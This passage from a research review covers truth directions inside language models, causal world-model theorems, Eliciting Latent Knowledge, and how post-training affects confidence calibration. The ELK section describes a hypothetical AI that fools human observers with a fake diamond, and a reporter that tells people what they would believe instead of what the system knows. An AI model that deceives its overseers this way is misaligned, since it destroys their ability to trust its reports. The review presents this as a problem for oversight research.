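Ravfogel and colleagues trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on this data. Its single attention layer combines information from the tokens so far by averaging over them. A normalisation layer then rescales the resulting vector of activations to a fixed length.

After training, the model compares the attribute it recalls with the attribute in the text. At x, it adds a vector for the recalled attribute g(x) and subtracts one for x. At y, it subtracts a vector for y and adds one for the subject to which y belongs, g⁻¹(y). Apart from a constant factor, the combined contribution is

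$$\bigl[\,c_1 u_{g(x)} - c_2 u_y\,\bigr] + \bigl[\,c_3 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - c_4 e_x\,\bigr],$$

where the vectors e stand for input tokens, the vectors u for output tokens, and c₁ to c₄ are positive weights. For "France, Paris", the recalled and stated attributes are the same, so the terms cancel (completely, if the weights are equal). For "France, Rome", all four terms remain. A false pair therefore leaves a longer vector than a true one.

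A linear probe cannot detect this difference before normalisation, because the activations are then the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the attribute. The activations for "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" therefore add up to the same total as those for "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris". Any linear score also gives both sets the same total, so it cannot put the two true pairs above a threshold and the two false pairs below it.

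Normalisation divides the activations by their length, which removes the obstacle. If all the weights are 1, the squared length at the token y is 2 for a true pair and 3 for a false one. A component that is 1 in both cases, such as the one that marks the token's position, becomes 0.71 after a true pair and 0.58 after a false pair, so a threshold between these values separates true pairs from false ones. The rescaling also sharpens the prediction of y′ after a true pair, which lowers the model's loss.

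### Two phases of learning

In a further experiment, training also changed the token vectors and the attention. With 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99, this model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches, but at that stage it gave g(x′) a probability near 100% even in false examples. A linear separation of true and false appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and at about the same time the model began to lower the probability of g(x′) in false examples.

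This order is to be expected, because the comparison needs the recalled attribute. Memorising also saves almost 9 bits per attribute when there are 512 possibilities, whereas tracking truth saves 0.08. A higher ρ delayed the separation, which still appeared at ρ = 0.999 but not at ρ = 1, where tracking truth saves nothing. The simpler model with fixed attention did separate true from false after training on true examples alone, but when its attention was also trained, it learned to ignore the first pair.

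Ravfogel and colleagues found the same two phases in small transformers with two to nine layers that they trained on English sentences. They paired statements from CounterFact, a set of simple facts, so that either both were true or both were false. They trained each model on only one kind of fact, so the experiment does not show whether one truth direction would work for several kinds.

### Evidence from news articles and pretrained models

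The same researchers checked the hypothesis on real text, using 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each event mentioned. Of the roughly 71,000 mentions labelled certainly true or certainly false, about 2.1% were certainly false. Both mentions were false in 0.090% of pairs from the same article, about twice the 0.044% expected if they were independent.

This is only weak support for the hypothesis. These figures imply that the label of one mention gives about 0.0003 bits of information about another, far less than the 0.08 bits in the artificial data. However, a model could combine evidence from many statements in a long article. The labels also record whether an article presents an event as having happened, not whether the article is right. An accurate report that two meetings did not take place would contain two "false" mentions.

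The tests on Llama-3-8B, a pretrained model from Meta, are more direct. Ravfogel and colleagues measured the probability it gave to the correct word in sentences about the language a person speaks. After two false sentences, the probability was 4.55 times lower than after two true ones. A linear probe separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. They then took the difference between the average activations for true and false statements and added three times that difference to the activations in one layer. This generally made the correct word more likely, even after false sentences. The direction of this difference therefore affects what the model writes, but the result does not establish that co-occurrence in the training text produced the direction.

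Snapshots of another model, Pythia-6.9B, taken during training gave mixed support for the mechanism. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000, the share of facts it completed correctly rose from 24% to 88%, and the AUROC of a probe for the truth of the preceding sentences rose from 0.59 to 0.83. But the separation grew gradually, not abruptly as in the small models, and there was no sign that normalisation created it. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one possible route to a truth direction and expect large models to have others.

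### When "true" means frequent

In the artificial data, the "true" attribute of a subject is the most frequent one. This is also the correct attribute, because the errors are random and no single wrong answer becomes more common than the right one. Errors in real text often repeat. If 70 of 100 texts on a subject make the same mistake, a model of this kind would memorise the mistake as g(x), compare the correct statement with it, and mark that statement as false.

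We would therefore expect such a truth direction to differ from the facts on popular misconceptions, facts that changed after most of the training text appeared, and obscure subjects where one mistaken source dominates. It could also partly track the type of source, because false statements in real text often differ from true ones in style and topic, and a model could use those differences as a proxy for truth. The artificial data was designed to have no such cues.

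### Why adapting to change requires a causal model

A system may also need to represent facts to perform well when its environment changes. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a result of this kind for agents, meaning systems that choose actions to achieve a goal. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and therefore the effects of an intervention, which is an outside change to one of the variables.

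The hospital with two types of scanner shows why a predictor may need a causal model as well as observed frequencies. In that hospital, 80% of the portable scans came from patients with pneumonia because doctors used the portable scanner mostly for sicker patients, but the figure would be the same if the scanner caused pneumonia. The two explanations lead to different forecasts only when the hospital starts to use the portable scanner for everyone. If illness influences the choice of scanner, the share of patients with pneumonia stays at 50%, but if the scanner causes the illness, the share rises to 80%. A system that has learned only the original frequencies has no basis for choosing between these forecasts.

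Richens and Everitt measure performance by regret, the expected loss in utility compared with the best possible decisions. They prove that if an agent has low regret under a sufficiently large set of interventions, one can use its decisions to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the variables that influence the outcome. The model's error shrinks in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and is zero for an optimal agent. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

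The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent should treat a patient whenever illness is more likely than not. The natural chance of illness is θ, but with probability q an intervention makes the patient ill regardless, and the agent knows q. The total chance of illness is then q + (1 − q)θ. If an optimal agent starts to treat at q = 0.375, the total must be 0.5 at that point, so θ = 0.2. The agent's decisions alone therefore reveal the natural rate of illness. With enough combinations of interventions, the method also recovers the relations between variables that the agent never observes.

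The theorem depends on strong assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine the outcome, and the best decision depends on how those variables behave.
- The agent knows which intervention has occurred and adapts without further training.
- Its regret is low for all mixtures of simple interventions on every variable in the environment.

Even then, the result holds for almost all environments and not for every one, because some finely balanced cases hide a variable's influence.

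A passive predictor need not have low regret under interventions. A base model minimises its average loss on one distribution of text, which does not guarantee a low loss under changes that the text does not cover. If two causal directions fit the training data equally well, lowering the loss on that data cannot show which is correct. Text includes reports of experiments and the consequences of actions, so a language model may learn many causal relations from it, but the theorem does not imply that it must.

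Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for an agent that pursues many goals in one environment. The environment is finite, its rules do not change, every state is reachable from every other, and the agent can observe its state fully. A goal has up to n steps in sequence, and the agent succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If an action leads from one state to another with probability P, one can estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

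$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most 0.075. But they also prove that if only the immediate result of an action counts, even an optimal agent's choices need not contain any information about P. Next-token training also scores each prediction on its immediate result. The comparison is loose, because a base model outputs probabilities and so does represent the text itself. But the theorem doesn't imply that the model also represents the world the text describes.

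*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent cannot fully observe and to agents that act partly at random, although the model one can recover from such agents is less accurate. These theorems concern information that a researcher can compute from an agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof does not show that an agent uses this information to plan, or what the agent knows.

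### Reporting what a model knows

Even if a model represents the facts, people still need a way to make it report them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault and predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan. Some plans might replace the diamond with a convincing fake. To predict the video correctly, the system would have to account for the replacement, but a person watching the video would not notice it.

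The proposed remedy is to train an additional part of the system, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the training answers for cases they understand. One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the system's own information into human terms. Another, the human simulator, predicts what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the video.

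| What happened | What a person would believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place | It is there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief took it in full view | It is gone | "No" | "No" |
| A fake has replaced it | It is there | "No" | "Yes" |

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 videos of the kinds in the first two rows, all labelled correctly by people. Both reporters give the same 1,000 answers, so they have the same loss under any scoring rule and are both perfectly calibrated on this data. Adding a million more such videos would not separate them. If people mislabel ten videos because the evidence misleads them, the loss favours the wrong reporter, because the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and fits all the labels, while the direct translator disagrees with the ten incorrect ones.

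Separating the two requires examples on which they disagree. Christiano and colleagues consider asking a person to operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. This penalises a reporter that imitates the people who were fooled, but not one that draws the best possible conclusions using human concepts. That reporter would fail only when the AI system exploits something no human understands. AI assistance could extend human understanding, but the system might still have learned facts that the assisted people had not. With or without assistance, a reporter limited to what people can understand could fit all the labels and still be wrong about the most sophisticated plans.

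Another approach is to choose between reporters by a property other than their fit to the labels, such as favouring those whose answers vary more with the system's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, a reporter that uses the internal state only as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider. Its answers vary with the internal state without reporting the system's knowledge.

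These arguments concern the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible way for it to fail, and they do not claim that training would usually produce the human simulator. Finding out which reporter training does produce requires experiments, such as those that train probes on deliberately ambiguous labels.

### Four conditions for calling an internal state a belief

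Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for treating an internal state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the state to be mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. If the state represents degrees of belief, it should do well on a strictly proper scoring rule. Accuracy is required because true beliefs should help explain why the model succeeds. However, researchers can only test accuracy on settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by scientists.

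Coherence requires the state to be approximately consistent. It should give the same value to different wordings of a claim and opposite values to a claim and its negation, and it should also treat combinations of claims consistently. Researchers can test this without knowing which claims are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should sum to 1. Herrmann and Levinstein showed in earlier work that probes that rely on accuracy or coherence alone can fail on negated sentences.

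Uniformity requires the same method of reading the state to work in every domain. A state would fail this test if true statements lay in one direction for cities and in the opposite direction for numbers. Use requires the model to rely on the state when producing its output, which a successful probe alone does not establish. Ravfogel and colleagues found a truth direction in Llama-3-8B with some evidence of accuracy and use, because the probe was accurate and changing the activations changed the output. But their tests of that model covered only one kind of fact and no negations, so they don't show whether the direction meets the coherence and uniformity requirements.

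Many theories of belief do not require an internal representation, as Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge. They look inside the language model because they consider its behaviour too limited to reveal stable beliefs. It outputs only text, has no clear preferences and cannot receive payment for accurate forecasts. Other researchers still rely on behaviour. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) attributes a belief to a model that consistently asserts a claim when asked about it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents, which use a language model to plan and act, have beliefs under theories based on behavioural dispositions.

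Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether behaviour is informative enough by inferring a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and using it to predict the model's responses to new prompts. This worked well for highly capable models, which suggests that behaviour reveals more than Herrmann and Levinstein assumed. But a purely behavioural definition of belief would count the human simulator as believing that the fake diamond is real, because it consistently gives that answer.

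The conditions may also be too weak. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a state can represent the world without being a belief, because truth is the standard of correctness for belief. A false belief is therefore defective, whereas imagining something false is not a mistake. If an internal state marks a popular misconception as true and so helps the model predict text, it is unclear in what sense the state is defective. Herrmann and Levinstein have the more practical aim of identifying states that are useful to treat as beliefs.

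Researchers often test whether a model uses an internal state by changing that state and checking whether the model behaves as if the world had changed accordingly. Richens and colleagues argue that this kind of consistency amounts to assuming that the model already has a causal model of the world, so treating it as proof of a causal model risks circular reasoning. The objection has less force against the narrower claim that a truth direction affects the output, which requires only a measurable effect.

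A state that tracks what most people believe could also come close to meeting all four conditions. It would be accurate on settled facts, work across domains and help the model predict text. Testing for coherence can sometimes expose such a state, because majority opinion can be inconsistent. For example, 60% of people may believe one claim and 60% another, while only 20% believe both. When it doesn't, researchers need claims that most people get wrong but that can be verified independently.

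## Measurements of language models' confidence and the effect of post-training

Theory gives a reason to expect base models to be calibrated, but most people use post-trained models and see only the text these models produce. Measured calibration depends on which model the researchers tested and how they obtained its confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model can be well calibrated by one kind of confidence and badly calibrated by another.

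### Four ways to obtain a confidence

The most direct measure of a model's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to the answer's tokens. If the answer has several tokens, researchers multiply their probabilities, so four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.66. Long answers therefore score low even when they are no less likely to be right. Researchers often correct for this by taking the nth root of the product, where n is the number of tokens. In this example, the fourth root gives 0.9.

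Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced a measure of confidence called P(True). They put the question and a proposed answer back into the prompt and asked the model whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". This reduces any open question to a choice between two tokens, so the wording and length of the answer do not directly affect the calculation.

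Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, used a version with "Yes" and "No", and divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.3, "No" has 0.1 and the rest is spread over other tokens, the confidence is 0.75. They also rescaled the probabilities of answer labels in classification tasks this way. Over seven tasks, the rescaling raised Gemma-3-4B's average AUROC from 0.54 to 0.75, but it made almost no difference for GLM-4-9B.

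Agreement among samples is the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer. It works for open-ended questions and does not need access to token probabilities, but it requires many runs. It measures how consistently the model gives an answer, so a misconception that the model repeats every time gets a confidence of 100%.

The last of the four measures is the number a model writes when asked how sure it is, and it is the only one users normally see. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that this number depends both on whether the model's internal state registers uncertainty and on whether the model expresses that uncertainty accurately. It also varies with the wording of the request.

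| Confidence | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | How likely this wording is, given the text so far | Close to 1 once the model's reasoning has settled on an answer |
| P(True) | How likely the model is to label a given answer true | Depends on the format and on who appears to have proposed the answer |
| Agreement among samples | How often the model gives an answer with the same meaning | Treats a repeated error as certainty |
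| Written number | Which number the model tends to write | Often bunched at a few high values |

Two of these measures can differ widely in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph, and rewarded it only for correct answers. The trained model's written confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance, while the average probability of the answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72. Both measures were badly overconfident, with an ECE of about 0.37. The token probabilities were too high because the model usually settled on an answer during its chain of thought, which made it nearly certain to write that answer afterwards. When the researchers trained the model on mathematics instead, neither measure was much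 better than guessing.

Tian and colleagues (2023), whom Damani and colleagues cite, found that the written confidence of some post-trained models was better calibrated than their token probabilities. One reason may be that token probabilities after post-training are often at their upper limit of 1. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that on MMLU, OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 for 45.7% of the questions, and GPT-4o did so for 22.7%. Adjusting the scores later cannot separate these answers, because they all start with the same value.

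### Measurements from 2022 and 2023

Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size and with worked examples in the prompt. But it also depended on the format, and replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse. Even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Choosing it correctly requires a model to judge each of the other options separately, not just compare them.

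P(True) tests this kind of judgement directly. For the models' own answers, it was poorly calibrated without examples and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples in the prompt, calibration was reasonable, and answers with P(True) above 50% were much more accurate than the rest. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC, so they mainly helped the models assign more accurate probabilities to a distinction they could already make. Showing a model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, mostly on questions with short answers.

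A language model has more difficulty judging its own answers than another model's, because it already rates the answers it generates as fairly plausible. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could more easily classify answers from smaller models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite more recent work showing that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it is presented as the user's.

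Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". For each question in the trivia dataset TriviaQA, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the training target. They then tested the 52-billion-parameter model on other kinds of question. A second version was also trained on arithmetic, programming and LAMBADA, a task of predicting the last word of a passage.

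| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

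The version trained on trivia was better at ranking arithmetic problems than trivia questions, but its probabilities for the arithmetic problems were less accurate. On LAMBADA it gave uniformly low probabilities, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. On GSM8K, more varied training improved both scores but changed the probabilities from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

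P(IK) might measure only how hard a question is for any model. To check this, the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each model predicted its own success somewhat better than it predicted the other model's success, so part of what it had learned about its success was specific to itself, but the effect was small.

In a shorter experiment, Kadavath and colleagues found that models were badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards responses that people rate highly. Most of the error disappeared when the researchers raised the temperature to 2.5, which divides the scores behind the probabilities by 2.5. With two options, this turns a probability of 99% into about 86%. The same temperature worked on three different tests. RLHF had therefore mostly exaggerated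 the models' preferences between options rather than scrambling them, although the researchers warned that more intensive training might cause damage that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 also documented the effect of RLHF on calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense summarise the evidence as showing that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that RLHF makes them less so, even when it improves accuracy. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam, using the probability each model gave its chosen option as its confidence. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with only 55% for answers to which GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability. The two models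 differ in more than size, so the comparison cannot establish that scale caused the improvement.

### What developers publish about current models

For their 2026 paper, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine models or model families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3. All the reports include results on dozens of tests, but none includes a calibration figure. They meant the review as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases. The omission is hard to justify on practical grounds, because most of these tests have answers that are either right or wrong. To compute calibration, a developer would only need to record a confidence with each answer.

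Outsiders therefore have little basis for comparing how often the leading models are confidently wrong. Dai and Wang's calibration figures for GPT-5.2 come from MMLU, whose questions are easier than those where knowing a model's confidence would be most useful. More figures are available for smaller models with public weights. Xie and colleagues tested five such models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on seven tasks. The average AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.81, and the average ECE between 0.11 and 0.26. All five models had their worst or nearly worst calibration on trivia questions without supporting text, where the ECE was between 0.18 and 0.41.

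The most extreme figures come from harder questions. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Cohere model on mathematics, rewarding only correct answers, and then asked it to write down its confidence in its answers on other subjects. On GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions, it was right 59.9% of the time and had an ECE of 0.400. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, it was right 5.1% of the time and had an ECE of 0.942. Accuracy and ECE add up to about 1 in both cases because the model wrote a confidence close to 100% for nearly every answer, so about 19 of every 20 SimpleQA answers were confident errors. The model was experimental and its final stage of training was narrow, so its error rates should not be read as estimates for commercial systems.

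### Supervised and reward-based training on the same model

Comparisons between different companies' models cannot show which part of post-training affects calibration. Xie and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on identical data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training with log loss on example responses. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, samples several responses to a question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The data covered all seven test tasks and included questions about whether an answer was correct.

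| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but their figures only partly support this. ECE fell under both methods, which they attribute to higher accuracy narrowing the gap between confidence and accuracy when confidence is already too high. AUROC barely changed under GRPO and fell under DPO, with the sharpest drop on GSM8K, from 0.77 to 0.63. The figures show more clearly that SFT did much better than either method on both measures.

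The developer had already trained the starting model with GRPO, so the experiment tests whether SFT can repair a model's calibration after reinforcement learning, not what each method does to a base model. Nakkiran and colleagues made that comparison for SFT and DPO with Mistral-7B and also found serious miscalibration only after DPO. Xie and colleagues also tested the model on the same seven tasks they trained it on. SFT with log loss on questions about correctness trains P(True) directly with a proper scoring rule, so good calibration on those tasks is to be expected and may not carry over to others.

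On open-ended tasks, the source of the fine-tuning examples also affected accuracy. Fine-tuning on the solutions supplied with GSM8K lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%.

Xie and colleagues also tested whether the difference matters in practice, using a system that looks up supporting text whenever the model's confidence is below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of trivia questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%, so only about 6% of answers had a confidence between those values. With the SFT model, the share rose from under 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the system using the SFT model searched for 58% of the questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain from searching for all of them.

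### Why maximising reward sharpens confidence

Suppose that, on a certain kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B the other 40%, and that the model cannot tell the cases apart. Let π be the probability with which it gives answer A. Under log loss the best value of π is 0.6. If training instead gives one point for each correct answer, the expected reward is

$$0.6\,\pi + 0.4\,(1-\pi) = 0.4 + 0.2\,\pi,$$

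which keeps rising until π reaches 1. The model then always gives answer A. Its token probability and the agreement among its samples are both 100%, although it is right only 60% of the time. A model that kept π at 0.6 would earn 0.52 points per question instead of 0.60, so this kind of training penalises calibrated answer probabilities.

Xie and colleagues make the same argument about GRPO and related methods. Each update shifts probability towards responses with above-average rewards, and even a slight advantage, repeated over many updates, can bring a response's probability close to 1. These methods limit the size of each step, but this alone does not limit the total change.

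DPO has a different loss with a similar effect. If r is the factor by which training has changed a response's probability, the loss for a preferred response w and a rejected response l is

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{r_w}{r_l}\right),$$

where β is a positive constant. Only the ratio between the two factors matters, and widening it always lowers the loss for that pair. With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.58 if the ratio is 10 and 0.41 if it is 1,000. No term compares the probability of a response with how often such responses are correct.

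The argument extends to a model's judgement of its own answers. If a model earns a point for each correct "Yes" or "No", it scores best by always replying "Yes" to an answer with a 60% chance of being right and always "No" to one with a 40% chance. P(True) would then jump from near 0 to near 1 where accuracy crosses 50%. Xie and colleagues observed such jumps in several models, and after their GRPO and DPO training, the jump on trivia questions occurred at close to 50% accuracy.

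If the reward depends only on the model's answer, it does not act on a confidence that the model writes afterward, so any change in that confidence is a side effect. In experiments by Damani and colleagues and by Finlay and colleagues, training with such a reward led models to write a confidence of about 100% almost every time.

### Rewarding calibration as well as correctness

One remedy is to include the written number in the reward. Damani and colleagues ask the model for an answer and a confidence q. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

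$$R = c - (q-c)^2.$$

The first term rewards correctness and the second subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence, as in the Brier score. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[\,p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\,\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q = p, so the best confidence to state is the actual chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct earns 0.49 on average if the model states 0.7, and 0.40 if it states 1. An answer with a 40% chance earns 0.16 on average if the model states 0.4.

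The reward needs the correctness term because the negative squared error alone would favor deliberate errors. A model that stated 70% confidence in an answer with a 70% chance of being right would receive −0.21 on average, but it could receive 0, the maximum, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Replacing the squared error with log loss would create the same problem even with the correctness term. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, below the 0 for a deliberate error. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with any proper scoring rule whose penalty is bounded, if the correctness term has enough weight, and that no finite weight is enough for log loss.

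This reward is closely related to the grading scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose to discourage guessing. A correct answer given with confidence q earns 2q − q², and a wrong one earns −q². These scores are exactly twice the average, over all thresholds t, of their scheme's score multiplied by 1 − t. Both schemes have the weakness of giving little reward for improvement on hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% increases the expected value of this reward by only 0.03, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A reward for correctness alone would add 0.10 in either case.

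Damani and colleagues varied the difficulty of HotpotQA questions by removing none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. Compared with training for correctness alone, the new reward lowered the ECE of the written confidence from 0.37 to 0.03. Accuracy was about the same, at 62.1% with the new reward and 63.0% with correctness alone. For a model trained on mathematics, the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

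They then tested the HotpotQA models on six other sets of questions. The base model had an average ECE of 0.40, the model trained for correctness 0.46, and the model trained with the new reward 0.21. A second model trained only to judge the first model's answers reached 0.24. Much of the improvement in ECE is therefore available without changing the reward, but this requires running two models. The new reward had a clearer advantage in AUROC, 0.68 compared with 0.58.

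Part of the benefit came from having the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving its confidence. Without this analysis, the ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 instead of 0.03. But asking the model trained only for correctness to write the same analysis barely helped, and its ECE was still 0.34. The confidences were also not fully consistent. For answers that exclude one another, they should add up to no more than 100%, but the total was only close to this on HotpotQA and exceeded it on unfamiliar questions.

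### Confidence before and after reasoning

Damani and colleagues obtain one confidence estimate from a model, after it answers. Finlay and colleagues argue that a model should give two, one before reasoning and one afterwards. Before reasoning, it can only estimate how often it would solve a problem of this kind, while afterwards it can also take into account how the attempt went. If 24 of 32 attempts at a problem succeed, their method, CALIBER, trains the first estimate towards 0.75 in every attempt. It trains the second towards 1 in the successful attempts and 0 in the others.

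The choice of target matters more for the second number. Training the first number on individual outcomes would add noise but leave its best value at 0.75, because the average of a set of ones and zeros minimizes the squared error. But training the second number on the group's success rate would discourage the model from distinguishing good attempts from bad ones. Swapping the two targets slightly improved a 7-billion-parameter model's calibration on familiar mathematics problems, lowering its ECE from 0.028 to 0.024. On three unfamiliar sets of questions, however, the original targets gave a lower ECE at both model sizes. For the 30-billion-parameter model on GPQA, the ECE was 0.025 with the original targets and 0.143 with the swapped ones.

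On the mathematics problems, CALIBER gave the 7-billion-parameter model an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.092 for the researchers' version of Damani and colleagues' method and 0.059 for the best of the other methods. For the larger model, several methods had similar ECEs. One of them produced an almost constant confidence near the model's overall accuracy, and had an ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of only 0.51. CALIBER had an ECE of 0.022 and an AUROC of 0.80.

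Finlay and colleagues used simplified versions of the competing methods, which made the comparison more uniform but may have understated what the originals can do. They also chose the best stage of training for each method using the same mathematics problems on which they report results, so those results are probably somewhat optimistic. The results on other subjects do not have this problem.

The model's own attempt changed the second number only slightly. On the unfamiliar questions, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5 percentage points when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when the answer was wrong.

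### Confidence bunched at a few values

When Finlay and colleagues applied all the rewards from the start, the first number collapsed to a handful of values and did not recover, so they had to begin by training it alone. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) study a related problem in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Before any training for calibration, three recent models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B) put fewer than 5% of their written confidences below 0.5, and most of the rest were at a few high values, even for wrong answers.

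Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model writes, so it rarely tries a low confidence and learns little about its value. If the model writes the confidence cᵢ with probability πᵢ, and that confidence has an expected reward uᵢ, the training signal for it is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar{u}),$$

where ū is the average reward over everything the model writes. Suppose that an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes 0.95 in 99% of cases and 0.3 in the other 1%. The signal in favour of 0.3 is about 0.004. If the model wrote each number half of the time, the signal would be about 0.106, or 25 times as large.

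When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward, the ECE fell but the AUROC did not rise. The model shifted its confidence among a few common values without learning to separate right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model produces 50 responses to each question, and the target confidence for each response is the average of the question's success rate and the response's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one, and the 50 targets average 0.6, the same as the success rate. About 61% of all targets are exactly 0 or 1, because the model gets many questions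 either always right or always wrong, so the researchers draw equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model learns its confidence from all of these responses but its reasoning only from the correct ones, to avoid training it to imitate mistakes.

Used alone, CalibSFT lowered the ECE on unfamiliar questions from 0.47 to 0.25, but it also lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. The model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely on average but distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones less well. Adding reinforcement learning reversed the drop in AUROC. Wang and colleagues tried five forms of reinforcement learning, and with each, starting from the CalibSFT model gave a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than starting from the original model, on both familiar and unfamiliar questions. With Damani and colleagues' reward, starting from the CalibSFT model gave an ECE of 0.18 instead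 of 0.31 on unfamiliar questions, and an AUROC of 0.71 instead of 0.69.

All three groups also trained a model for correctness alone, so readers can compare how well the gains carry over to unfamiliar questions. Each cell in the table below gives the ECE on familiar questions, then the average ECE on unfamiliar ones.

| Experiment | Correctness only | With training for calibration |
|---|---|---|
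| Damani and colleagues, trained on HotpotQA | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.03 / 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues, trained on mathematics | 0.26 / 0.49 | 0.10 / 0.25 |
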